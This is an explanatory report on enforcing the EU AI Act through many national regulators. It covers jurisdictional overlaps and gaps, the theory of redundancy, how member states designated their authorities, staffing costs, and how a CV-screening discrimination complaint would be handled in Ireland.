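# Enforcing AI rules through many agencies, and the gaps between regulators

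## Why many agencies enforce AI rules, and how shared enforcement can fail

Governments mostly enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI) through regulators that existed before the rules. A data protection authority examines what an AI system does with personal data, a financial supervisor examines how a bank uses it to grant loans, and a product safety agency examines whether it can injure someone. Often a coordinator also works to align the regulators, with or without the power to give them orders. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets up the most elaborate arrangement of this kind. Britain and the United States also rely on existing agencies but have less AI-specific law at national level.

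One reason to have existing regulators enforce AI rules is that they already know their sectors and have inspectors, lawyers and legal powers. But a harm may fall outside every regulator's authority, or several regulators may be able to act and each leave it to the others.

### One system, several regulators

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common AI tools by the laws they trigger, and places software that reads job applications and ranks candidates under two. The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. A rejected candidate who suspects discrimination can also turn to equality law and the body that enforces it in their country.

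A further regulator may be involved because EU law separates an AI system from the model inside it. Here the system is the CV-screening tool, and the model is the trained component the tool relies on. The company selling the tool may well have licensed the model from another firm, but it is the provider of the system because it puts the tool on the market under its own name. The employer who uses the tool is the deployer. Nannini and colleagues point out that the maker of the model and the maker of the system can be different firms with different duties, and they may answer to different authorities.

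Which rules apply to an AI system depends more on what it does than on how it works. An assistant that processes invoices raises questions of data protection. If the same assistant assesses people's creditworthiness, it becomes high-risk under the AI Act, and if it gives investment advice, securities law applies as well. AI therefore has no natural boundary that would let a legislature assign the whole subject to one regulator.

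A legislature could still create a single AI agency to receive all complaints and bring scarce technical staff together. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, doubt that such mergers deliver what their advocates hope. Their main American example is the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001. Disputes over who investigates drug trafficking continued after the merger. They argue that merging agencies mostly moves their disputes inside the new agency. An AI agency also could not take over the regulation of medicine, credit and employment without absorbing most of the existing regulators, so it would still end up sharing cases with them.

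Leaving everything to sector regulators avoids that upheaval, and it may be enough for a harm that falls within one sector. American finance shows how it can fail. Five federal agencies each supervised their own part of the industry, and critics called the result both duplicative and inadequate, because some firms had several regulators while certain non-bank institutions had none. Congress responded in 2010 with the third design, sector regulators plus a coordinator. It kept most of the existing agencies and created a Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for risks to the whole system.

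### The EU AI Act in outline

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the EU's approach to enforcement a hybrid. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which companies can build into many systems.

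The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their uses. It bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or to keep a medical device safe, must meet strict requirements, including on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know that they are talking to a machine. Everything else counts as minimal risk. The Act classifies models separately. A general-purpose model is in the "systemic risk" class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it. Its provider must then evaluate the model and assess its risks. This class is the closest the Act comes to a category for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

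Every member state must have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the private assessors, called notified bodies, that certify some high-risk systems before sale. Once a system is on sale, the market surveillance authority can demand documents, test the system, order the provider to fix or withdraw it, and impose fines. One market surveillance authority in each country is also the single point of contact, through which other countries and the Commission reach its other authorities. Fundamental rights authorities, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, keep their existing jobs and powers, and may obtain AI Act documentation from the market surveillance authority when they need it.

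At EU level, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and some AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Office needs national authorities to take coercive measures on a country's territory. The AI Board, with one representative per member state, coordinates by advising and encouraging cooperation. A scientific panel and an advisory forum supply expertise.

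In July 2026 the EU amended the Act's timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; deadline for countries to name their authorities |
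| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

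No market surveillance authority can therefore enforce the high-risk duties for the CV-screening tool before December 2027. Even then, a tool that was already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly, although a provider or deployer whose tool is meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In the meantime, the rejected candidate can rely on data protection law and equality law.

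### Overlaps and gaps

There is an overlap where two or more regulators have power over the same conduct, and a gap where no regulator has that power or those that have it cannot or do not use it.

Gaps arise in three ways. The first is a legal gap, where no statute gives anyone the power to act and only a legislature can fix the problem. The American non-bank lenders fell into this kind of gap, and the CV-screening tool is in one for now with respect to the high-risk duties.

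In a capacity gap, by contrast, the power exists but nobody is in a position to use it. Either the government has not appointed the authority, or the authority lacks the staff, money or technical skill for the job. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of single points of contact covered eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin. Governments can close such gaps without a new law by appointing people and paying them.

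A waiting gap occurs when several authorities have the power and means to act, but each holds back because another might act. More staff will not necessarily help, because somebody still has to decide which authority goes first. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that this kind of abdication is the most common result when a legislature gives two agencies the same task.

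The three gaps look the same from the outside, because in each case nothing happens. One can also lead to another. When the European Union postponed the high-risk duties, its legislators mainly cited delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A capacity gap thus helped produce a legal gap, since the rules were postponed partly because the regulators meant to enforce them were not in place.

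It can also be hard to tell whether an agency lacks a power or does not want to use it. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) describes American agencies that "under-reach". The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered them. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it could not regulate tobacco as a drug, and later announced that it could. An agency's statement that a problem is outside its remit is therefore weak evidence of a legal gap.

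According to Gersen, a legislature that grants authority chooses whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover the whole field or only part of it. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies receive authority over the same issue, and "underlap" when neither does. Both problems tend to come from vague drafting, since a statute that leaves it unclear whether two agencies have authority often leaves it unclear whether either does. Faced with such a statute, agencies that want to grow will both claim the issue, while agencies that want to avoid more work, or can barely handle what they have, will both find reasons why it belongs to the other. Gersen reports only mixed evidence for the popular view that agencies seek to expand their power, so there is a serious possibility that both will decline to act.

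### Redundancy as insurance

Legislators tend to see overlap between regulators as a problem. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, which explain its purpose, state that the Commission and the national authorities should ensure that supervision does not create overlaps. An older argument holds that the benefits of overlap outweigh its drawbacks.

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argues that redundancy makes public bodies more reliable. He begins with a flight on which something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concludes that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". In a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warns that an organisation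 with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" would have no way of detecting error. Freeman and Rossi give a regulatory example. If the agency responsible for offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection might still find that the same rig falls short of international ones, giving regulators a second chance to prevent a disaster.

Overlapping authority can make regulators much less likely to miss a harm. Suppose, for illustration, that three regulators each have power over a certain harm, each catches it half the time, and their successes and failures are independent. All three would miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), while a single such regulator would miss it 50% of the time.

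If each regulator relaxes because the other two exist, and its chance of catching the harm falls to 20%, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The three together then do slightly worse than one diligent regulator working alone, at three times the expense. They have to relax a lot for this to happen, though, since the break-even point is a detection rate of about 20.6% each. If they relax only to 35%, they miss the harm about 27% of the time, which is still far better than one diligent regulator would do.

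*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) explains why agencies might reduce their effort when they share a task. Earlier research had treated an agency's effort as fixed. In Ting's mathematical model, a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies have their own policy preferences and can choose how hard to work. Each agency benefits from the others' work, so each is tempted to let the others do it, which economists call the free-rider problem.

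In Ting's model, having several agencies can still help: it brings the outcome closer to the legislature's wishes when the agencies' aims are far from the legislature's. When even one agency already shares the legislature's aims, redundancy helps less, and several agencies may do worse than one. The legislature may also not need redundancy if it can take away an agency's jurisdiction, because that threat can keep a single agency in line. In Europe, the threat is weak against data protection authorities because EU law guarantees their independence. Ting's result is theoretical and does not measure how much a real regulator reduces its effort when a second one is added. The arithmetic above suggests that the case for or against overlap depends on that amount.

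The example also assumed that the regulators' errors are independent. Gersen credits the political scientist Jonathan Bendor with the point that duplication protects best when agencies' errors are uncorrelated. If all three regulators learn about harms from the same source, such as the provider's own incident reports, they will all miss any harm the provider leaves out. In the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together, three regulators who each catch half the harms will still miss half.

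If one of the three diligent regulators is missing because its government never appointed it, the chance of a miss doubles to 25%. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the AI Act's institutions as adequately resilient because, with 27 or more national authorities, others may compensate if one fails. That is plausible for a product sold across the EU, since an authority in another country may spot the defect. It is much less plausible for a system that one city uses to check welfare claims, which no foreign authority is likely to encounter. The paper also reports that only three of the 27 countries had designated both of their required authorities by early 2025, so many of the authorities that could provide backup were not yet in place.

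### Tools for coordination

Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" because agencies that share a field seldom do exactly the same thing. They distinguish four situations. Agencies may have essentially the same function, as the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust. They may do related jobs in neighbouring areas, as when the Food and Drug Administration covers most food and the Department of Agriculture covers meat and poultry. They may have different missions that conflict, as when border police operate on protected land. Or every agency may have to consent before a project goes ahead, which gives each a veto. The CV-screening tool mostly fits the third situation. Three agencies could examine the same ranking of candidates for different reasons: a market surveillance authority to check whether the product meets its requirements, a data protection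 authority to check whether the employer processed personal data lawfully, and an equality body to check whether anyone suffered discrimination.

The tools for coordinating agencies with overlapping responsibilities range from light to heavy. A statute can permit one agency to consult another, which changes little, or require it to. Under the US Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult the wildlife authorities before major actions, and the advice works almost as a veto because an agency that ignores it risks penalties and defeat in court. Agencies can also sign agreements that divide up the work, or write a joint rule, as the US environmental and road safety agencies did for vehicles. The White House can review what agencies propose and press them to coordinate.

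Interagency agreements alone do not guarantee effective coordination or consistent oversight. By 2010, American food safety involved more than 15 federal agencies and 71 interagency agreements, and government auditors had found ineffective coordination and inconsistent oversight in 2008. The EU also has no body in a position like the White House's. The AI Act, as amended, requires market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights authorities to cooperate closely and exchange information. This is a form of mandatory consultation, but the AI Board above them can only advise.

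Coordination is best suited to waiting gaps, where agencies may only need a rule about who acts first. It can't give them legal powers or staff they lack. It can also weaken the protection against error that Landau valued. Regulators who share one case file and defer to one technical assessment will save money and contradict each other less often, but if that assessment is wrong, they will all repeat the error.

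## How EU countries chose their AI authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act gave every EU country until 2 August 2025 to name its market surveillance authorities, notifying authorities and single point of contact. The authorities must act independently and impartially, and governments must give them enough staff, money, technical means and infrastructure to do their work.

Governments make most of the other decisions about how to supervise AI. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, notes that they may arrange supervision to suit their "organisational characteristics and needs". They can create a new authority or use an existing one, and name as many as they like. The Act mentions the single point of contact only four times and never defines its tasks.

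Countries' choice of authority is limited in some areas. Financial supervisors must normally oversee the AI that banks and insurers use in their financial business. For high-risk AI in policing, border control, courts and elections, a country must choose either its data protection authority or another body with comparable guarantees of independence.

### Late appointments

Pinto surveyed the 27 countries on 23 July 2025, just over a week before the deadline. Thirteen governments had not announced which bodies they would choose, and 21 had not put an implementing law before parliament. Only Denmark and Lithuania completed the legal steps on time.

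Pinto gives three reasons for the delays. In France, the choice reportedly took months because officials could not decide which authority should get which powers. Luxembourg's government sent parliament a bill well ahead of time, but parliament was still examining it when the deadline passed. In Germany, an early election in 2025 slowed the work.

Nine countries had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a guide to the AI Act. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a bill or an announcement, or had named only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had not formally named any.

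Germany and Poland, in the middle group in June, have since passed their laws. The German law took effect on 29 July 2026 and most of the Polish law on 11 August, which brings the total to at least eleven. France, Spain and the Netherlands had only draft laws in mid-June, although Spain's supervisory agency already existed.

Elections and parliamentary timetables seem to account for more of the delays than the number of authorities does, even though a government that spreads the work over many bodies has more to negotiate. Ireland named 15 market surveillance authorities and Finland also spread the work widely, yet both were among the nine. Spain set up its AI agency in 2023, before the Act was in force, but in June 2026 it was still waiting for the law that would settle its notifying authority. Luxembourg, which wanted one main authority, was waiting too. The comparison is rough because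 it covers so few countries.

Governments did better with fundamental rights authorities, which they had to list by 2 November 2024. Italy was still missing from that list in August 2025, but all 27 countries were on it by June 2026. This was easier because governments only had to identify existing bodies responsible for protecting rights.

### Which bodies governments chose

The table shows some of the main designs as the Future of Life Institute described them in June 2026, with the later German and Polish laws added.

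| Country | Who supervises AI systems | Notifying authority | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | The same commissioner | Named |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Innovation Agency | Named |
| Germany | Telecoms regulator at the centre, with product, financial and state authorities | Telecoms regulator and existing product bodies | Law in force since July 2026 |
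| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency, with financial supervisors | Agency for Digital Italy | Law in force since October 2025 |
| Spain | Dedicated AI agency, with sector bodies | A government directorate for AI (proposed) | Agency since 2023; law still a draft in June 2026 |
| Poland | New AI commission | Digital minister | Law in force since August 2026 |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | National Accreditation Authority | Decree of 2025 |
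| Luxembourg | Data protection authority as main body | Three bodies | Bill in June 2026 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Four bodies | Legal instrument of 2025 |
| Finland | Several existing bodies | Four bodies | Law in force since January 2026 |
| Netherlands | Ten sector authorities | The same ten | Draft of April 2026 |

Communications regulators are the most common choice. They are, or are due to become, the lead authority or contact point in Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium's coalition agreement suggests it will make the same choice. In April 2026, Cullen International, a telecoms and digital regulation research firm, found that nine of the 19 countries it looked at had given telecoms regulators some enforcement role. These regulators already employ engineers and deal with technology companies, which probably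 explains part of their appeal.

Germany assigns supervision to whichever authority has the most relevant expertise, which the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the agency for telecoms and other networks, calls a hybrid approach. The financial supervisor BaFin remains responsible for finance, the federal states' media authorities for media, and product safety authorities for their products, so that companies keep dealing with officials they know. The Bundesnetzagentur covers fields that had no product regulator, including AI for managing workers, running critical infrastructure and teaching. It also runs a central complaints office, which the federal government (Bundesregierung) described in a speech to parliament as an easy way for citizens to report breaches.

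The published *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible wherever the law names no other authority. This default guards against the "underlap" that Gersen described, since a use of AI that nobody foresaw will still have a supervisor.

The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill the German government sent to parliament in March, makes an exception for AI used by a federal state's public bodies, leaving it to authorities under that state's own law. A committee of the Bundestag, the lower house, later recommended amendments, so the final law may differ. Under the bill, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the CV-screening tool when a private company uses it to hire, but a state authority would supervise it when a state ministry does. In Cyprus, the Commissioner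 of Communications would be responsible in both cases.

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, calls the overall design pragmatic in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, but warns that the split between federal and state authorities could create a patchwork if the 16 states do not coordinate. The states can avoid this by delegating their supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur.

Countries with one prominent AI authority still divide enforcement among several bodies. An analysis by the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, lists Italy's central bank and its securities and insurance supervisors alongside the cybersecurity agency. Spain's draft law would have the AI agency enforce most of the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for five of the eight groups of high-risk uses, including hiring, while other bodies would enforce the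 rest. Spain's agency would therefore be closer to a strong lead regulator than to the single AI agency discussed earlier.

Data protection authorities wanted a large role in enforcing the AI rules. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings them together, recommended that governments choose them for high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, and consider them for other high-risk uses that affect personal data. It cited their independence and their experience with how AI affects fundamental rights. Data protection authorities will handle many of the same cases anyway, because a system that ranks people nearly always processes data about them. The case for choosing them is weaker for AI in a lift or a machine tool, where the danger is physical and the data may not be about people.

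Governments mostly gave data protection authorities a share of enforcement. Denmark and Malta made theirs market surveillance authorities alongside other bodies, and the Dutch draft has the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate share coordination. Only Luxembourg planned to make its data protection authority the sole lead. Some countries in Pinto's survey gave theirs no role. The German bill created an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur for the sensitive uses in policing, borders and justice.

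### How independent the authorities are

Hungary made a government minister its market surveillance authority. A minister seems unlikely to be independent of the government when overseeing a public body's use of an AI system. Ireland's first contact point was also a minister, although the government planned to hand the role to a new National AI Office by August 2026.

The German bill has a special rule for federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur believes that one of them is breaking the AI Act in handling taxes, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. It can set a reasonable deadline, and if the two have not agreed by then, the ministry takes over the case. The tax authorities report to the ministry, so by withholding agreement the ministry could end up deciding a case about its own administration.

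Poland created a new regulator, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence. The lower house of parliament appoints its chair, with the upper house's consent, for a five-year term that gives the chair some independence from the government of the day. In Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), 22 civil society groups asked the speakers of both houses to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing before the first appointment.

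On 11 September, Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that the only candidate so far was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry. Civil society groups used the hearing four days later to question her about the regulator's independence, according to *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. The lower house appointed her on 18 September (Rzeczpospolita, *Sejm*, 2026).

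Her background does not show that she will favour her former ministry, and few people know both AI and public administration. But the ministry also provides the commission's administrative support, and the digital minister is Poland's notifying authority. As a safeguard, the law requires the commission's employees to act independently when they carry out its tasks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). The first real test of the commission's independence will probably be a complaint about an AI system that the government uses.

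### What the counts measure

The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark's choice of authorities as clear. A law in force since 2 August 2025 made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the contact point. It also made the data protection authority and the Court Administration market surveillance authorities. Yet a year later the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not named its supervisors.

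The article is about the transparency rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026, such as the duty to label deepfakes and to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. The responsible ministry said it was still working out who would supervise them. The previous government had introduced a bill on supervision, but the bill lapsed because of the March 2026 election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The two accounts are compatible if the 2025 law covered only the rules that already applied then, chiefly the bans. In that case, Denmark could count as having named its authorities even though none of them had the power to enforce the newest rules.

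The European Commission's figure of eight contact points in March 2026, by contrast, is too low, partly because the Commission has been slow to update its list. Its web page, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, shows blanks for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, although all four had named their authorities according to the Institute's count. The page also marks three of its eight entries as awaiting a final national decision, including Slovenia's, although the law there took effect in November 2025.

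CMS's figure of about 2,000 market surveillance authorities is much larger because it counts bodies that already enforce product rules. CMS writes that the member states notified their authorities as required and that the EU published the resulting list. But its references lead to lists of these existing bodies, in 38 categories that include toys, lifts, fireworks, tobacco and crystal glass. CMS's examples include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Such bodies would have an AI case only if a product in their field contained AI. The figure is best read as a rough ceiling on how many offices might one day handle such a case, and it does not show that governments met the deadline in Article 70.

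Pinto counted such product authorities only if a national law or draft named them, and found between one and 13 market surveillance authorities in each of the 14 countries whose plans were public. A newer count, published on 1 September 2026 in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), found 72 regulatory bodies, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, across the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

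Cabas Arráiz also classes about two thirds of the 30 countries as federated and eight as centralised. These labels depend heavily on judgement. The eight include the Netherlands, whose draft law spreads the work over ten authorities, but not Cyprus, which the Future of Life Institute uses as its example of a centralised country. They also include Austria and Belgium, although neither had formally appointed any authority as of June. The general finding that most governments prefer to share the work among existing bodies fits the other surveys, but the exact percentages do not mean much.

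CMS worries that so many authorities will interpret the Act differently. It counts more than 2,200, including 208 fundamental rights authorities. Far fewer will actively interpret the Act for some years, since the high-risk duties have not begun and many product inspectors will rarely see an AI system. But even a few dozen authorities could disagree about what the Act means.

### Staff and money

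The German bill estimates what the Act will cost each federal authority.

| German federal authority | New posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 | €6.2 million, plus €6.3 million in running costs |
| Federal cybersecurity office | 13 | €2.5 million |
| Technology office for the security services | 8 | €1.5 million |
| Federal data protection commissioner | Not stated | €1.0 million |
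| Federal institute for occupational safety | 5 | €1.0 million |

About 33 of the Bundesnetzagentur's 43 posts are for specialist work and ten are for support. The running costs are mainly for IT systems, a link to the EU's database and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. The specialist team would be about the size of the Commission's unit for evaluating AI models, which had 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

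According to the bill, AI supervision in Germany would cost about €49 million a year. The federal government would pay €15.9 million, and the 16 states and their municipalities would pay €33.1 million, or about two thirds. This reliance on many separate budgets strengthens Bitkom's point about a patchwork, because a wealthy state may hire AI specialists while a poorer one gives the task to an inspector who already has a full workload.

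It is too early to say whether 33 specialists are enough. Most of the work will arrive with the high-risk duties in December 2027, and the government plans to review the staffing. An authority can hardly recruit for a task it has not yet been assigned, and Pinto warned in 2025 that late appointments could delay recruitment and internal reorganisation. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives the late countries time to catch up if they use it to hire.

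Poland has set deadlines for its AI commission that make understaffing risky. A company can describe an AI system it uses or plans to use and ask the commission to confirm its interpretation of the law. The commission normally has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it doesn't answer in time, the company's interpretation counts as accepted, according to Gabriela Bar, a lawyer interviewed by Rzeczpospolita. A company that follows the opinion is also protected if the commission later changes its mind. Bar welcomes the certainty this gives businesses, but an overworked commission could end up approving doubtful systems because it missed the deadline.

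### What a missing authority means for someone harmed

Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can use its powers against the provider. Without an authority, companies must still follow the Act, because EU regulations bind them directly, but nobody can receive complaints or use those powers. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

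The Act has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions since 2 February 2025, but Poland's procedure for complaining to the new commission opened on 28 October 2026, almost 21 months later. Krzypkowska has said that the first inspections will cover emotion-inferring systems and apps that make fake nude images of people. There seems to be demand for the procedure, since Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), an interview published on 30 September, reported that the first complaints were arriving before it opened.

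Someone in this position can still use data protection and equality law. A worker whose employer analyses their facial expressions, for example, can go to the data protection authority. These routes deal with how the employer treated one person, so they are less suited to showing that a product is faulty for everyone or to making its provider withdraw it. A fundamental rights authority may also need documents it can get only through a market surveillance authority. In June 2026 all 27 countries had listed their fundamental rights authorities, but many had not formally appointed a market surveillance authority. Six had appointed neither of the two kinds of authority that Article 70 requires (market surveillance and notifying), and most of the twelve in the middle group had only a bill, a proposal or an announcement. The effect is limited for now because providers of high-risk systems do not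 yet have to produce most of that documentation.

Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry told B.T. that businesses cannot postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year, and should be able to expect an authority to guide them.

If a government misses the deadline, the Commission can open an infringement procedure, which begins with a formal letter and can end at the EU's Court of Justice. It has done this under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which required every country to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator by 17 February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission decided to take the Czech Republic, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to court. Poland had not appointed a coordinator, and the other four had not given theirs the powers to do the job.

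In those four cases, the country had named a coordinator but given it no powers, and the Commission treated that as a breach of the law. By that standard, counts of named authorities overstate how far countries have complied with Article 70, and Denmark's lack of supervision for the transparency rules would also be a breach. Court action is also slow. The Commission decided to go to court fifteen months after the deadline for naming coordinators, and a judgment takes longer still.

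## How authorities within one country share a case

After a country appoints its authorities, they have to decide which of them handles each complaint. Suppose a woman in Ireland is rejected for a job within minutes of applying, after a CV-screening tool ranked her near the bottom. She suspects the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment, which would disadvantage many mothers. A small Irish firm sells the tool, which it built on a model licensed from an American company.

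Ireland is a useful example because its new AI law sets out the route such a complaint takes. The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, passed the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) in July, and it takes effect in stages that the enterprise minister chooses. Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of parliament, that the law adds the institutions, procedures and penalties needed to enforce the EU's AI Act.

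### Who receives the complaint

The Oireachtas gave the applicant two places to complain, a market surveillance authority or Ireland's new AI office, which is the country's coordinator and single point of contact. The second option is useful because few applicants will know which of 15 authorities covers hiring software.

The Irish office makes an initial assessment of the complaint. It can then send the complaint to a regulator, send it to the Commission's AI Office if that body supervises the system, or take any other action it considers appropriate. If it sends the complaint on, it must tell the complainant in writing. The regulator then makes its own initial assessment. It can dismiss a complaint that is trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith, pass the complaint to another regulator, or take no further action.

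Her complaint could stall at this stage. The Irish section on complaints sets no deadline for either assessment and no limit on transfers, and only the Irish office has to tell her about a transfer. Each regulator's own procedures may fill some of these gaps. Article 85 of the AI Act obliges authorities to take complaints into account in their work but gives her no right to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, she can go to court if the data protection authority has not told her within three months how her complaint is progressing.

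Once the high-risk duties apply, a case can also start with a report from the provider. A breach of EU anti-discrimination law caused by a high-risk system counts as a serious incident, which the provider must report within 15 days of learning of it. The market surveillance authority must then inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and has seven days to take appropriate measures. These deadlines are much firmer than any that apply to a complaint, but they start only when someone at the provider or the employer notices the problem.

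### How Article 74 divides the work

Article 74 of the AI Act assigns many high-risk systems to authorities according to the product or organisation involved. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the article's current wording.

If the AI is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, the authority that inspects the product also checks the AI. It follows the procedures in that product's safety law where these protect people as well as the AI Act's do. Under a 2026 change, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write the Act's safety requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

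Financial supervisors oversee high-risk systems at banks and insurers only when the systems' use is directly connected with financial services. The data protection authority or a comparably independent body covers policing, border control, courts and elections, but it may not interfere with judges' work. Countries may depart from the product and financial rules "in appropriate circumstances" if the authorities involved coordinate.

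The CV-screening tool fits none of these categories, so whichever authority the country has chosen for hiring checks it. This is probably true even if the employer is a bank, since recruiting staff is not a financial service. The financial supervisor would then check the bank's credit-scoring system, while another authority checked its hiring tool. If a police force used the tool to recruit officers, the hiring authority would probably check that use too, because the Act classifies recruitment separately from police work.

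Who supervises also depends on who built the tool. A separate firm built this one, so the case stays with the national authorities. If the American company had built it on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the company as provider.

### The banks' fear of conflicting supervisors

Before the AI Act became law, some people worried that it would give banks too many supervisors. Clancy (2024), in *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, reported a policy-maker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. One supervisor might accept a bank's credit-scoring system while another rejected it.

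The main reply is that the Act makes exceptions for finance. It puts financial supervisors in charge of overseeing banks' high-risk systems, and it now bars the Commission's AI Office from overseeing systems that financial institutions provide for their own financial services. National authorities that supervise banks in the European Central Bank's supervisory system should also send the ECB any information that might matter for its work.

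These carve-outs deal with most of the original worry but don't cover every case. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a company that also made the underlying model. The Commission's AI Office would supervise the seller, and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank. The European Central Bank might also examine the system for its effect on the bank's soundness. The Act requires these bodies to cooperate and inform each other, but the finance provisions do not specify whose view prevails. The risk of conflict is therefore larger for banks that buy AI than for banks that build their own.

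### Which bodies can act now

The applicant does not have to wait for the high-risk duties, because other laws already cover parts of her complaint.

| Body | What it can examine | When |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Whether the employer used her data lawfully and let software decide alone | Now |
| Equality body or tribunal | Whether the employer discriminated against her | Now |
| Market surveillance authority | Whether the tool uses a banned practice, such as inferring workers' emotions | Now, if the country has given an authority the power |
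| Market surveillance authority | Whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight | From 2 December 2027, unless the tool is exempt |
| Commission's AI Office | Whether the American company meets its duties for the model | Since 2 August 2026 |

Under data protection law, much depends on how the employer used the ranking. The employer may argue that a recruiter made the decision, so the GDPR's restriction on decisions by software alone does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this defence in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning may cover a CV ranking if recruiters look only at the top ten names, but is unlikely to if they read every application and treat the ranking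 as a minor aid.

Equality law addresses her suspicion more directly, but she needs evidence. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must show that there was none. A single rejection proves little, and she cannot see how the tool ranked the other applicants. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in 2012, in the case of Galina Meister, a rejected applicant in Germany. It held that EU law did not entitle Meister to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer.

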